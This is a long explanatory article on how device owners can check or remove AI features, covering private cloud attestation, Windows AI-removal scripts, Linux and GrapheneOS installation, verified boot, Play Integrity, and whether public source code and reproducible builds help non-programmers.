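There is a further question of whether the published programs match source code that people can read, which is what reproducible builds are for.

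In June 2026, Apple began extending the system to Google's data centres for the most demanding tasks. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple still controls the software, and its devices trust only versions it has approved. Apple also keeps a tamper-evident record of the Google hardware. But it planned to phase in the protections over a summer preview period, so early users may not have had all of them at first.

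In July, Apple added a pop-up that asks for permission before AI features send data to Google Cloud, as MacDailyNews' *Apple intros permission popup for AI features sending data to Google Cloud* (2026) reports. Some users may assume that Google can read their data, though the system is designed to prevent this. To make an informed choice, they would need to understand attestation or trust someone who does.

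### Similar systems from Google and Meta

Google announced its own version, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. TechInformed's *Google launches Private AI Compute for cloud Gemini with on-device level privacy* lists two early uses, Magic Cue suggestions on the Pixel 10 phone and summaries in Google's Recorder app. Google has published a tamper-proof record of its server software and the results of an independent audit. Meta has built a comparable system, Private Processing, for AI features in WhatsApp.

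Google also plans to give its system a memory. Until now, the system has erased everything at the end of each task. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the system will store information so that an assistant can continue a conversation on another device. Google says the keys that unlock this information will exist only on the user's devices.

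Keeping a memory on the server would be convenient, but users would have to take more on trust. If a server keeps nothing, there is no stored history for anyone to steal. If it keeps a memory, privacy also depends on how well the system protects the keys and on the server erasing the readable copy it makes each time it uses the stored information.

These systems protect only the features that use them. A chatbot app on the same iPhone sends its data to its developer's servers, and Apple's log does not record what happens there.

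### Agents on the device and agents on a server

Where an AI agent runs affects how much its user can check. An agent that runs on the user's own computer normally stores its notes, settings and activity logs there. The user can open these files, delete them and confirm they are gone, though copies may remain in backups. The user can also disconnect the computer from the internet to see what still works.

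Many agents run only partly on the user's computer. The program may be on the user's disk while the AI model is on a server, in which case every prompt leaves the computer. If the model is local too, the user can keep prompts on the computer, but opening the model's file doesn't make its parameters understandable.

When a user deletes a conversation with an agent that runs on a server, it disappears from the screen whether the company has erased every copy, kept one in a backup or merely hidden it from the user. The audit by Kochar and colleagues covered only what companies document, and outsiders can't test deletion conclusively because they can't search a company's storage. For the same reason, they can't confirm that a company follows the retention periods it publishes.

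Deletion is even harder to confirm when one agent passes work to another. In an example from Kochar and colleagues, a user asks an agent to book a trip. The agent hands the task to an AI travel agent, which uses a booking system and contacts a hotel's agent. The user's name and travel dates have reached three other systems, but the user typically knows only about the first agent. If they later ask that agent to delete everything, they cannot tell whether the other three systems have also deleted their data.

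## What does it take to replace or rebuild a device's software?

An owner who can't find the right switch, or can't tell whether it works, can instead remove the software that contains the feature. There are four main ways to do this:

| Method | Equipment | Time | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a removal script on Windows | The PC | Under an hour, including a backup | Trusting a stranger's code, losing useful features |
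| Install Linux on a PC | A USB stick and a drive for backups | An afternoon | Losing files, missing familiar programs |
| Install a ready-made system on a phone | A supported phone, a cable and a second device | An hour or two | Erasing the phone, apps that refuse to run |
| Compile that system from source | A powerful Linux computer and a supported phone | Days at first, then hours for each update | Falling behind on security updates, losing the signing keys |

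The times are rough estimates for someone who already has the equipment and runs into no serious problems. All four methods can remove AI features that have no off switch, but they don't affect AI in websites and apps the owner uses afterwards.

### Removing AI components from Windows

RemoveWindowsAI is a free script, a series of commands that runs as a program, for removing AI features from Windows 11. In *Remove Windows Ai*, its developer, zoicware, says it disables Copilot, Recall and the AI functions in programs such as Paint, Notepad and Photos. It also deletes the packages that contain AI features, including some that Windows treats as non-removable, and tries to stop Windows from reinstalling them. After each Windows update, it can look for new AI features and remove those too. The script can't disable some features, so users have to turn those off by hand.

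Running the script is quick. The technology site Chipp.in describes five steps: open the Start menu, type "PowerShell", choose to run it as administrator, paste one line and press Enter. A window then lists the options, all selected. HotHardware's *Tired Of Windows 11's AI Bloat* calls the process "pretty simple".

It is much harder to judge whether running the script is wise. The pasted line downloads it and runs it immediately, with the power to change almost anything on the computer. Some antivirus programs flag the script as malicious. zoicware calls this a false alarm and tells users to turn off the antivirus program temporarily or add an exception. That may well be true, but someone distributing real malware would give the same advice. zoicware suggests that anyone who is unsure first test the script in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one, though people who know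 how to do that seldom need the advice.

Users can fully reverse the script's changes only if they turned on backup mode before running it. It's also easy to remove too much. For example, the script disables Voice Access, which lets people control a PC by speaking, so someone who can't use a keyboard could lose their main way of operating the computer.

Android Debug Bridge, a command-line tool for Android, can remove many preinstalled apps for the current user, even if they have no uninstall button. The phone still runs its manufacturer's system, and the original copies of the apps stay in the system image. A factory reset therefore brings them back, which makes mistakes easier to undo.

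### Installing Linux on a PC

Linux is an open source operating system that comes in many free versions, called distributions. Replacing Windows with Linux removes Copilot and Recall along with the rest of Windows. EFF's *How to Opt Out of the Major Operating Systems* (2026) presents Linux as the way to opt out "for those who dare to try it".

The process has six steps:

1. Back up any important files.
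2. Download a distribution that suits beginners.
3. Write it to a USB stick with a program such as Rufus, which erases the stick.
4. Restart the PC and press a key, often Delete or F12, to open its startup settings.
5. Move the USB stick ahead of the hard drive in the startup order.
6. Start Linux from the stick, try it out, then choose to install it.

According to Which?'s *Should you switch your Windows 10 PC to Linux*, the hardest part of switching to Linux can be getting the computer to start from the USB stick. The settings for this differ between manufacturers, and they are on a screen that loads before Windows and that most people have never opened.

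Trying Linux first is fairly safe. GetGNULinux's *Try or install* explains that a system running from the USB stick doesn't touch the hard drive, though it may take five minutes to start and will be slow. The owner can use this trial to check that the Wi-Fi, printer and sound work. Installing Linux is riskier because replacing Windows normally erases the files on its drive. Many Windows programs won't run on Linux without extra software, and some won't run at all.

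Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Ask a security trainer* points out that most people don't know they can remove a computer's operating system and install another. Even those who know may need help. The *DIY Install Guide* from End of 10, a campaign to move old Windows 10 computers to Linux, recommends getting support in person and offers its instructions to people who feel technically able to manage alone.

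Non-experts sometimes succeed in installing Linux. In November 2026, TechRadar's *'Disenchanted by Big Tech'* profiled four people who had switched within the previous six months, including a clinical psychologist and an artist. It credits easier installers and AI chatbots' help with configuration problems. But the article is about people who switched, so it doesn't show how many others gave up. Users can also avoid installation by buying a PC with Linux already on it.

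### Installing GrapheneOS on a phone

GrapheneOS is a version of Android that focuses on privacy and security. Its developers start with Android's published source code, add their own protections and leave out Google's apps and services. This removes Google's AI features, such as the Gemini assistant and AICore, all at once. Owners can add Google's apps later, but these run as ordinary apps without special access to the system.

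GrapheneOS's official *Web installer* runs in a browser such as Chrome or Edge. It supports 21 devices, all Google Pixels from the Pixel 6 onwards. The owner needs a USB cable and a computer, or another Android device, with 2 GB of free memory and 32 GB of free storage.

Before starting, the owner should copy everything important off the phone. The installation then goes like this:

1. In the phone's settings, tap "Build number" repeatedly to reveal a hidden menu for developers.
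2. In that menu, turn on "OEM unlocking". This permits changes to the bootloader, the program that starts the operating system and decides which systems may start.
3. Restart the phone while holding the volume-down button, then connect the cable.
4. Click a button in the browser to unlock the bootloader, and confirm on the phone. This erases all data.
5. Click to download GrapheneOS, then click to install it and wait.
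6. Click to lock the bootloader again, and confirm on the phone. This erases all data a second time.
7. Start the phone and leave the option to disable OEM unlocking selected.

The older method uses typed commands. GrapheneOS says that people who choose it need to install the right tools and understand the process well enough not to follow the instructions blindly. The browser installer handles most of this, so someone who can follow written steps carefully has a reasonable chance of finishing.

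The first obstacle can arise at purchase, because some carriers sell Pixels with bootloaders that owners can't unlock themselves. The hardware is the same as in other Pixels, but a code stored on the phone at the factory disables unlocking. The carrier may be able to remove this lock remotely, though GrapheneOS warns that it probably won't. The owner might discover the problem only when the option in step 2 doesn't work.

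Small misunderstandings can also take a long time to fix. In *Error in installation guide*, schweizer reported on the GrapheneOS forum having lost three hours and blamed the instructions, but had actually confused "OEM unlocking" with "USB debugging", another setting in the same menu. In *Stuck at first installation steps*, a user unlocked the phone and downloaded the system, but couldn't install it or lock the bootloader to start again.

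Both users were asking for help, so their stories show where an installation can fail but not how often it does. To measure that, a usability test would need to give the installer to a range of phone owners and count how many finished. The OECD's survey gives some reason for caution, since many adults could manage only tasks with an explicit goal in one familiar environment. The GrapheneOS guide states each goal explicitly, but users have to work on two devices and in menus that few people have seen before.

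Owners can go back to Google's system with a similar browser tool, after an extra command to remove the GrapheneOS key from the phone.

People with other phones have fewer good options. LineageOS, another system based on Android, supports phones from many manufacturers, but its users usually have to leave the bootloader unlocked, which weakens the phone's security. iPhone owners can't switch, because Apple provides no way to unlock the bootloader.

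### How a phone checks its own software

The bootloader is part of a chain of trust, in which each piece of software checks the next before running it. The checks rely on digital signatures. A developer signs the software with a private key, and the phone uses the matching public key to confirm that nobody has changed it since. On a Pixel with GrapheneOS, the process works roughly like this every time the phone starts:

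1. The main chip checks the firmware against a public key that the manufacturer permanently recorded in the chip at the factory.
2. The last piece of firmware to run loads the GrapheneOS public key, which the installer stored in a separate security chip.
3. It uses this key to check the operating system, and also checks that nobody has replaced the system with an older version that has known security flaws.
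4. If everything matches, Android starts. If someone has altered part of the system, the phone won't read the altered data.

This process is called verified boot. Google's own system goes through the same checks, except that its public key is built into the firmware. Android Open Source Project's *Boot flow*, part of Google's documentation for manufacturers, recommends showing the result to the owner by colour:

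| State | Bootloader | Operating system | What the owner sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Locked | The manufacturer's | No warning |
| Yellow | Locked | One signed with a key that someone added | A notice that the phone is loading a different system |
| Orange | Unlocked | Any | A warning that attackers might be able to get at stored data |
| Red | Either | Corrupt or missing | An error message |

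A phone with GrapheneOS and a locked bootloader is in the yellow state. It shows the notice for ten seconds at every start. The notice includes a fingerprint of the key, a string of 64 characters on recent Pixels, which the owner can compare with the official one on the GrapheneOS website. A mismatch could mean that the phone contains a malicious imitation of GrapheneOS. People who don't want to compare 64 characters can use an app called Auditor. Because a compromised phone could display a false result, Auditor shows the result on a second Android device or through the project's optional monitoring service, which checks the phone on a schedule and can send alerts by email.

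Unlocking the bootloader turns off this protection. Someone who then has the phone for a few minutes could install an altered system that records the owner's passcode. If the owner stops the installation after step 5, the phone works normally but isn't protected from tampering.

The loss of data is deliberate. If unlocking left the files in place, a thief could unlock a stolen phone and install a system designed to read them. Unlocking therefore destroys the information the phone needs to decrypt its storage, so even a complete copy of the storage is useless, and the owner has to start again with an empty phone.

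### How apps can refuse a changed phone

Apple's devices use attestation to check the company's AI servers. On Android, an app's developer can also use it to check the owner's phone. Most developers who do this use Google's Play Integrity service. The app requests a report, Google returns a verdict on the phone, and the developer's server decides what to do.

Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* describes three levels. "Basic" integrity means that the app is running on a physical Android device. "Device" integrity requires a locked bootloader and a certified system from the manufacturer. "Strong" integrity also requires a security update within the last year. Since May 2025, all three have relied on evidence from the phone's hardware, which is harder to fake. These are the results that the rules imply for four phones:

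| Phone | Basic | Device | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified system, locked, recently updated | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Certified system, locked, no update for over a year | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| GrapheneOS, locked, recently updated | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Any system, unlocked | Pass | Fail | Fail |

Google stresses that the service doesn't block anyone, because developers choose how to use the verdict. A bank might ask for extra identification or stop its app from opening, which can leave the owner of a GrapheneOS phone unable to pay a bill.

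The available evidence suggests most apps don't check. MacDonald and Herwig (2026), in *AttestLens*, searched the code of 125,421 Android apps from April 2025 for traces of Play Integrity or its predecessor, SafetyNet, which Google had shut down that January. They found no trace of either in 89.7% of banking apps and 86.7% of apps with at least a million downloads. Many of the remaining apps contained only SafetyNet. Their counts imply that about 2.5% of the banking apps and 9.3% of the popular apps referred to Play Integrity.

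These figures probably understate the trouble for an individual. Someone with 40 popular apps would have about four that contain Play Integrity code, if their apps were typical of that group. Not all of them would reject the phone, but losing one important app is enough to make switching impractical. The researchers also gave a small local bank's app the same weight as a national bank's, and developers can detect altered phones in other ways. On the other hand, LWN's *Graphene OS* reported a few apps requesting a check in 2025 but none refusing to run. LWN advises testing important apps before committing to the system.

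### Compiling the system from source

People who want to change the code of GrapheneOS, rather than use it as it comes, have to compile it. Compiling turns source code that people can read into a program that a phone can run. The Android Open Source Project, through which Google publishes Android's code, sets much higher hardware requirements than the GrapheneOS installer:

| | Browser installer | Compiling Android 17 |
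|---|---|---|
| Memory | 2 GB free | At least 64 GB in total |
| Storage | 32 GB free | At least 400 GB free |
| Operating system | Windows, macOS, Linux, ChromeOS or Android | Linux |
| Processing time | Short enough to wait for | About 6 hours with 6 processor cores, or 40 minutes with 72 |

Google itself uses the 72-core machines. Other projects require somewhat less memory. GrapheneOS's *Build* gives a minimum of 32 GB. CalyxOS, another Android-based system, has the same minimum but recommends 64 GB or more, and warns that the first download is about 100 GB.

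Hardware is the easier part, since anyone can rent a powerful computer online. The builder also has to

1. download the source code and verify that it is genuine,
2. extract the files for their model of phone from Google's official software,
3. compile the system,
4. create a set of private keys and sign the system with them, and
5. install it and lock the bootloader.

Iowa State University's *AOSP build instructions* describe a similar sequence of steps for Pixels but include a warning that it has been tried only on a Pixel 5. Someone with another model may have to work out the differences alone.

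After installing the system, the builder has to keep it updated. Pixels receive security updates every month, and the phone will accept only updates signed with the builder's own keys. At six hours each, 12 full builds a year take 72 hours of computer time, plus the builder's time for fixing anything that goes wrong. Builders who lose their keys have to erase the phone and reinstall the system with new ones. If they include the update app but forget to point it to their own server, the phone will repeatedly download the official GrapheneOS update, reject its signature and delete it.

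Compiling the system achieves almost nothing for someone who only wants to get rid of AI features, because the ready-made version already comes without Google's AI. It is useful for people who want the phone to behave in a way that no existing system offers, or who want to check that the official version matches its published code. A phone owner who compiles the system but misses several security updates may end up worse off than one who installed the ready-made version through the browser.

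### What stays closed after a rebuild

Even a system that the owner has compiled contains software the owner can't change. Several of a phone's components run their own firmware, including the modem, which connects to the mobile network, and the accelerator, which speeds up AI models. Manufacturers generally keep the code for this firmware secret.

Publishing a phone's firmware code wouldn't be enough to let owners change the firmware. GrapheneOS explains that the hardware accepts only firmware with the right signature, so a version that someone else compiled won't run, even if the code is identical. Owners could use the published code to check the official version but not to replace it. The signature requirement is meant to keep attackers from replacing the firmware, which would give them control of the phone before the operating system starts.

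Closed firmware in the accelerator matters less for controlling AI than it might seem, because the accelerator has no model to run unless the operating system or an app supplies one. The modem is a bigger concern for people who worry about surveillance, since it communicates with the outside world and they can't inspect its code.

### Is it getting easier to switch?

GrapheneOS will soon be available on phones other than Pixels. In August 2026, Motorola announced support for it on its 2027 flagship phones, starting with a conventional model, then two folding ones. Slashdot's *Motorola's 2027 Flagships Will Officially Support GrapheneOS* (2026) reports that the phones will come with Motorola's usual version of Android and that owners will be able to switch to GrapheneOS. They will have to install it themselves, but the manufacturer's support makes it less likely that the phone will block the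 installation.

The Signature 27, Motorola's first phone with planned GrapheneOS support, costs $1,600, according to Slashdot's *Motorola's Ultra Premium Smartphone Is Its First With GrapheneOS Support* (2026). It went on sale before the end of November, but Sharma (2026) reports in *GrapheneOS says Motorola jumped the gun with the Signature 27 launch* that GrapheneOS won't support it until 2027 because Motorola still has to deliver the necessary firmware and software updates.

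Other changes have made switching harder. Samsung's 2025 version of Android, One UI 8, removed the option to unlock the bootloader, even in countries where owners had been able to use it. In March 2025, Google moved all of Android's development to its internal systems, so outsiders now see new code only when Google releases it. That June, it published Android 16 without the Pixel configuration files it used to include, so alternative projects had to recreate them.

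Google has also tightened the rules for installing apps. In August 2025, it announced that certified Android phones would block apps from developers who hadn't verified their identity, starting in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand in September 2026. After protests, it promised a way for experienced users to install these apps. The rule makes it harder for malware authors to stay anonymous, but it affects volunteers who publish free replacements for the apps that come with a phone. The rule doesn't apply to GrapheneOS, which isn't a certified system.

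Google and Samsung can therefore block a way of replacing a device's software if it depends on their code or bootloader, even if others make the installer easy to use. Motorola's decision matters because it makes GrapheneOS less dependent on Google's phones.

### How many people switch?

People who replace their operating system are clearly a small minority, though nobody has an exact count. The web analytics company StatCounter put Linux at about 5% of US desktop usage in June 2025, a record at the time. StatCounter counts visits to a sample of websites, so it misses people who block its tracker, and Linux users may be more likely to do so. Its figures also don't separate people who installed Linux themselves from those who bought a computer that came with it.

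Download counts are even less reliable. TechRadar mentions reports of millions of new Linux downloads after Microsoft ended free support for Windows 10. One person may download several distributions and install none, while a volunteer at a repair café may use a single download for 50 computers.

Alternative phone systems have a much smaller share. Google said in 2021 that more than 3 billion Android devices were active, so a system with a million users would have a share of about 0.03%, or one device in 3,000. Google also expected its stricter Play Integrity rules for "device" integrity to affect only about 0.4% of results. This is only a rough indication of how many phones have been altered, because it leaves out those that were already failing the check and the actual effect varies between apps.

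Few people replace their phone's system, so doing so currently gives very few owners any control over AI features. That doesn't prove the installation is too hard, since some people have never heard of the alternatives, some own a phone that can't run them, and many are happy with what they have.

### Should owners be able to unlock their devices?

Manufacturers have good security reasons for locking a bootloader. The lock protects a stolen phone and makes it hard for malware to hide in the operating system. Google also recommends warning users who unlock their phones that a custom system doesn't get the same level of testing as the original. A criminal could install an altered system on a used phone, lock it again with their own key and sell it to someone who ignores the yellow notice.

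Separately, banks and other companies worry about fraud. MacDonald and Herwig cite Google's statement that apps with Play Integrity features see 80% less unauthorised use. Google has an interest in promoting its service, and the researchers found that most apps that call Play Integrity also use other defences, so Play Integrity probably doesn't account for the whole reduction. Still, a bank that has to compensate fraud victims can reasonably want to know whether a phone is secure.

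GrapheneOS's *Attestation compatibility guide* accepts that aim but argues that Play Integrity checks the wrong thing. Android's hardware can report which key signed the operating system. A bank could keep a list of trusted keys, including the 21 for GrapheneOS, and accept any locked phone that uses one of them. It would still reject unlocked phones and systems signed with any other key. The developers say their system is more secure than those the banks accept, and that apps reject it in order to enforce "Google's business interests rather than security".

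The GrapheneOS developers have a stake in their own system, but Google's rules support part of their argument. A phone running its manufacturer's system can pass the "device" check after more than a year without a security update, while a fully updated GrapheneOS phone fails. This suggests that the check isn't designed only to keep insecure phones away from apps such as banking apps.

The accusation about motives is less convincing. MacDonald and Herwig found that most references to Play Integrity come only from code the app's developers got from someone else, such as a ready-made tool for blocking bots. Some of these developers may not have considered GrapheneOS. Others may not want to evaluate every alternative system and keep its keys up to date when so few customers use one.

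The way Pixels already handle the bootloader is a good compromise. The phone comes locked, unlocking it erases the data, and the owner can lock it again with a different system. This preserves most of the protection against thieves and tampering. A permanent lock adds some safety for people whom a scammer might talk into installing a malicious system, though the scammer would first have to persuade them to erase their phone. But once the manufacturer stops providing security updates, a permanent lock prevents the owner from installing a system that still gets them.

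## Does public source code help people who cannot read it?

GrapheneOS and Linux exist because developers could read and change code that other people had published. Most device owners can't read code, so it's less obvious what they gain from its publication. Supporters of open source argue that these owners benefit from the work of people who can. Sceptics reply that the freedom to read and change code is only nominal if few people can use it.

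### The case for public code

The Free Software Foundation campaigns for software that its users control. According to the GNU Project's *Free Software Movement*, a page from the project behind much of the software in Linux systems, users should have four freedoms:

- Freedom 0: run the program for any purpose.
- Freedom 1: study how it works and change it, which requires the source code.
- Freedom 2: give copies to other people.
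- Freedom 3: give other people modified versions.

The foundation prefers the term "free software", but nearly all open source programs qualify.

Only freedom 1 requires programming skill. Freedom 3 is the most important for people without that skill, because a programmer who removes an unwanted feature can share the result with them. Users can also pay a programmer of their choice for help. *Increased security through open source* (2008) argues that users can choose and hire their own evaluator for a program, and that several independent teams can check the same code. With closed software, only people the supplier has approved can read the source.

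Public source code can help people who cannot read it because one person who finds a flaw can protect everyone, whereas each user has to find a switch in a settings menu separately. A tiny minority of experts could therefore be enough. In an invented example, one user in 100,000 reads the code, and each reader has a 10% chance of spotting a particular flaw. A program with two million users then has 20 readers, and the chance that at least one of them spots the flaw is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

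### The case that the freedom is nominal

In the same example, a program with 20,000 users would probably have no one reading its code. Even a popular program may have no readers if everyone assumes someone else has checked it. Hiring an expert is realistic for a company or a city government, but hardly for someone who wants to know what a free keyboard app does with their messages.

Sceptics can also point out that people usually run a program that someone else compiled, and it may not match the source code that experts have read.

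Neither side disputes that most people can't use freedom 1 themselves. They disagree about whether other people's use of it helps. For that to happen, five conditions have to hold:

1. Someone competent examines the code.
2. That person is independent of the supplier.
3. The program on the device matches the code they examined.
4. Their findings reach users.
5. Users can act on the findings, by updating or switching.

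### Does anyone independent examine the code?

Two security failures test the first two conditions. Heartbleed was a mistake in OpenSSL, a free library that many websites use to encrypt connections. In a function called "heartbeat", one computer sends another a short text and states its length, and the other sends the text back. OpenSSL didn't check the stated length, so an attacker could send one letter, claim it was 60,000 letters long, and receive whatever came next in the server's memory, possibly including passwords.

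One of OpenSSL's four core developers reviewed the code and missed the mistake, which entered the public repository on 31 December 2011. It stayed there for two years and three months, until Neel Mehta of Google and a team at the Finnish security company Codenomicon independently found it at about the same time. By then, about half a million secure web servers were vulnerable.

The backdoor in xz, a compression program included in most Linux systems, was deliberate. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years gaining the maintainer's trust, while other accounts, probably fake, pressed him to share control. In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version that would let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected computers through SSH, a tool for logging in remotely.

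Andres Freund, a software developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor while investigating why SSH logins were using too much processing power. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He published his findings in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) about five weeks after the first backdoored release, before most Linux distributions had included that release in their stable versions.

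| | Heartbleed | xz backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A mistake | Sabotage by a maintainer |
| Time unnoticed | 2 years and 3 months | About 5 weeks after release |
| Who found it | Google and Codenomicon | A Microsoft developer |
| First clue | Security research | Slow logins |

In both cases, people independent of the project found the problem, which supports the optimistic view. The way Freund found the backdoor does not support it, because he noticed slow logins, which someone could also notice in closed software. Public code helped him afterwards, when he compared the released files with the repository to work out what had happened.

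Independent review mattered most with xz, because the attacker was one of the people responsible for checking the code. A project with one or two maintainers has little protection if one of them is malicious.

Heartbleed also shows that software can have many users without having many people reading its code. OpenSSL was receiving only about $2,000 a year in donations. The Linux Foundation set up a fund for critical projects and offered to pay for two full-time OpenSSL developers, but only after the flaw became public. Users then benefited from experts whom someone else had hired.

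These cases can't show whether open code is safer than closed code. A flaw in closed software may stay secret even after its supplier finds it, so the known failures of the two can't be compared fairly.

### Does the program match the code?

In a lecture in 1984, the computer scientist Ken Thompson explained how a program could be malicious even if its source code was clean. The attack, known from the lecture's title as "trusting trust", uses the compiler:

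1. The attacker changes a compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the computer's login program.
2. They also make it add both of these tricks whenever it compiles a new version of the compiler.
3. They compile the altered compiler, then delete the malicious lines from its source code.
4. Anyone who reads the source of the login program or the compiler now finds nothing wrong. But the compiled compiler still adds the password, and so does every new compiler made with it.

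Thompson suggested that it might be more important to "trust the people who wrote the software", but trust in people isn't always enough. In 2020, attackers broke into the system that the company SolarWinds used to compile its software. The system added malicious code to the product, which SolarWinds then signed with its genuine key.

Reproducible builds offer a way to detect such tampering. A build is reproducible if anyone can compile the same source with the same tools and get an identical program. The check works like this:

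1. The distributor publishes the source code and a record of the exact tools it used.
2. Someone else installs the same versions of those tools on their own computer.
3. They compile the source.
4. They compare the result with the distributed program, bit by bit.
5. If the two differ, someone investigates. If they match, an attacker would have had to tamper with both builds in the same way.

Most differences are harmless. For example, programs often contain the time of compilation or the name of the folder, so developers have to remove these before the comparison is useful.

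A match doesn't rule out Thompson's attack if everyone uses the same corrupted compiler. In 2005, David A. Wheeler proposed compiling the compiler's source with an unrelated second compiler, then using the result to compile the same source again. If the second result is identical to the original compiler, the attack could remain hidden only if both compilers contained the same malicious code.

Debian, one of the largest Linux distributions, has made the most visible progress. Reproducible Builds' *Supporter spotlight* (2026) interviews Jochen Sprickerhof, who works on the service that rebuilds Debian's packages, the units in which it distributes software. The service could reproduce only about 33% of them in 2024 but over 98% by September 2026, with more than 650 packages still to be reproduced. Most of the failures had come from the rebuilding infrastructure or outdated tools rather than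 the packages themselves.

In *bits from the release team*, Gevers (2026) announced in May that Debian would keep new packages out of its next release if nobody could reproduce them. The rule also applies to updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. Gevers later added that maintainers could request exceptions.

Debian 13, the current stable release that people already use, is somewhat behind. In a talk the same month, *reproduce.debian.net*, Levsen (2026) gave a figure of 95.6% for its packages compiled for ordinary PCs. The figure for its security updates was 82.7%, although only 15 source packages caused the failures.

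Debian users can check with two commands whether the packages on their computers are reproducible. On the system in Levsen's example, 60 of 2,268 packages weren't. But this check only looks up other people's results, so the user still has to trust whoever did the rebuilding. Levsen asked for more volunteers to run independent rebuilding services so that users wouldn't have to put all their trust in one person.

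Figures for other software vary widely. Reproducible Builds (2025) quotes 99.5% for SUSE's business version of Linux. Reproducible Builds (2026) summarises two studies with less encouraging results, one of Android apps from the open source store F-Droid and one of packages for Python, the programming language used for much AI software.

| Software | What people tried to reproduce | Identical |
|---|---|---|
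| SUSE Linux Enterprise Server 16 | 3,319 source packages | 99.5% |
| Debian | Packages it distributes | Over 98% |
| F-Droid | 18,904 app versions that had been reproducible when published | About 78% |
| Python packages | Popular releases, rebuilt with two automated tools | 15.4% and 19.1% |

The F-Droid figure combines two results. The researchers could still compile 83% of the app versions, and 94% of those were identical to the originals. Missing components caused most of the failures to compile. For Python, a tool that ignores harmless differences accepted 60% to 79% of the rebuilds made from matching source code. A low score therefore means that a simple comparison can't clear most packages, not that most are suspicious.

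App stores can also break reproducible builds. In October 2025, the Reproducible Builds project reported that Google's Play Store had done this to Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

Reproducibility wouldn't have stopped the xz backdoor. Part of it was only in the release files, which distributions use to compile the program, so a second builder would have produced the same backdoored result. As Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) explains, someone who looked only at the public repository wouldn't have noticed anything wrong. Preventing this also requires checking that the release files match the repository. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences have built a tool that does this for Python packages.

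### Who wants reproducible builds?

Fourné, Wermke and colleagues, in *It's like flossing your teeth* (2023), interviewed 24 developers with experience of reproducible builds. Eighteen said their main motivation was better software quality. Eleven said users had asked for better security, sometimes specifically for reproducible builds, but these requests came from a small group of security-minded power users.

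Twenty-three of the 24 participants couldn't name a security incident that reproducible builds had prevented or caused. The other had found a package that accidentally contained its developer's secret passphrase. This is weak evidence of a practical benefit, especially since most of them came from the Reproducible Builds project's mailing list and were probably enthusiasts.

However, some of the benefit may be hard to see, because an attack that never happens leaves no incident to report. Fourteen participants said that reproducible builds protect developers from coercion. A criminal has less reason to threaten a developer into adding malware if other people would notice that the program no longer matched its source.

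### Do findings reach users, and can they act?

Heartbleed, which had a memorable name and a logo, received far more publicity than most security flaws. In a survey that April, 60% of American adults had heard of it, and 39% of internet users had taken steps to protect their accounts, such as changing passwords.

Those users couldn't fix the flaw, because it was on other people's servers. SecurityWeek reports that all but five of the 100 most popular websites were safe within 24 hours, and that the vulnerable servers among the top 500 were safe within 48 hours. Progress stalled after about two weeks. Two months after disclosure, 3% of the HTTPS sites among the top million were still vulnerable. In 2019, a search found about 91,000 internet-connected devices that still had the flaw.

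Public code let OpenSSL's developers and everyone who used the library share a fix quickly, but it didn't ensure that anyone installed it. Similarly, a fix may not reach a phone or television owner if the manufacturer includes an open source component and then stops providing updates.

In the xz case, ordinary users had to do almost nothing, because Linux distributions went back to an older version and delivered it through their update systems. When the fourth and fifth conditions work well, they usually work this way. The finding reaches a maintainer, who acts for everyone, and most of the people protected never hear about it.

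### Browsers without AI

Users can also switch to a fork, a separate version of a program that other developers create from its public code. Forks are the most direct way for open source to help people who want less AI but can't program, because one developer removes the feature and everyone else only has to install the result.

Waterfox is a fork of the Firefox browser. Its developer responded to Mozilla's plan to put AI at the centre of Firefox in *No AI\* Here* (Kontos, 2025), promising that Waterfox wouldn't include large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. He made an exception for simpler tools, such as a translator that runs on the user's device. Waterfox had already removed Firefox's data collection and sponsored content.

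Installing another browser is much easier than replacing an operating system, and the owner doesn't have to erase anything. A programmer can write a script that removes AI features from Windows, but can't legally publish a complete version of Windows without them, because its source code is closed.

Very few people do this work, however. Alex Kontos has spent nearly 15 years building and maintaining Waterfox, a fork of Firefox. Maintainers of a fork like this have to keep adopting Firefox's security fixes and removing or disabling its new AI features, which gets harder the more they change the browser.

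A fork also depends on its parent's survival if its team is too small to maintain a browser engine alone. One user on Mozilla's support forum dismissed LibreWolf, another fork, as "quite literally Firefox with only a few tweaks", and argued that it wouldn't save users if Firefox made a disastrous decision.

Larger teams can become more independent. After the Heartbleed bug was found in OpenSSL, the developers of the OpenBSD operating system forked the code and released their own version, LibreSSL, within about three months. They were still releasing new versions in 2025. Most critics of an AI feature don't have the OpenBSD developers' programming experience and an operating system of their own to protect.

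Kontos gives no user numbers for Waterfox, so his account doesn't show how many people have moved to it. Firefox has since introduced a switch for AI enhancements, which is easier for existing users than changing browsers. The freedom to fork may still help them, because a company whose users can leave for a nearly identical program has more reason to provide a switch. But there is no direct evidence that forks influenced Mozilla's decision.

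### Do ordinary users rely on code being public?

Most ordinary users don't have the technical knowledge to understand even a bug report. It is therefore implausible that they can easily judge whether to trust an open source product by analysing its code, bug reports and other project data, although *A Systematic Literature Review on Trust in the Software Ecosystem* (2022) suggests that end users can.

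The available studies mostly asked technical people. In *Summary Analysis of the 2017 GitHub Open Source Survey* (2017), about 59% of respondents thought open source software was generally more secure than closed software, and 7% thought it was less secure. GitHub is a website where programmers share code, so its users are not a neutral group.

Even technical people often rely on others when deciding which software to trust. Participants in *I inherently just trust that it works* (2024), a study of privacy software for data analysis, mostly said that open code helped them trust the software, and many wanted to be able to verify it. Some also relied on the reputation of the institution behind it, such as Harvard. In *TrustSECO* (2021), people who choose software components called the number of users an important sign of quality. One would trust a package with 300,000 users over a new one with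 five, but admitted the new one might be better.

Popularity is a reasonable shortcut for judging whether someone has checked a program's code, but OpenSSL was extremely popular when it contained the Heartbleed vulnerability. A large number of users is very weak evidence of checking if experts rely on that number instead of reading the code and the other users do the same.

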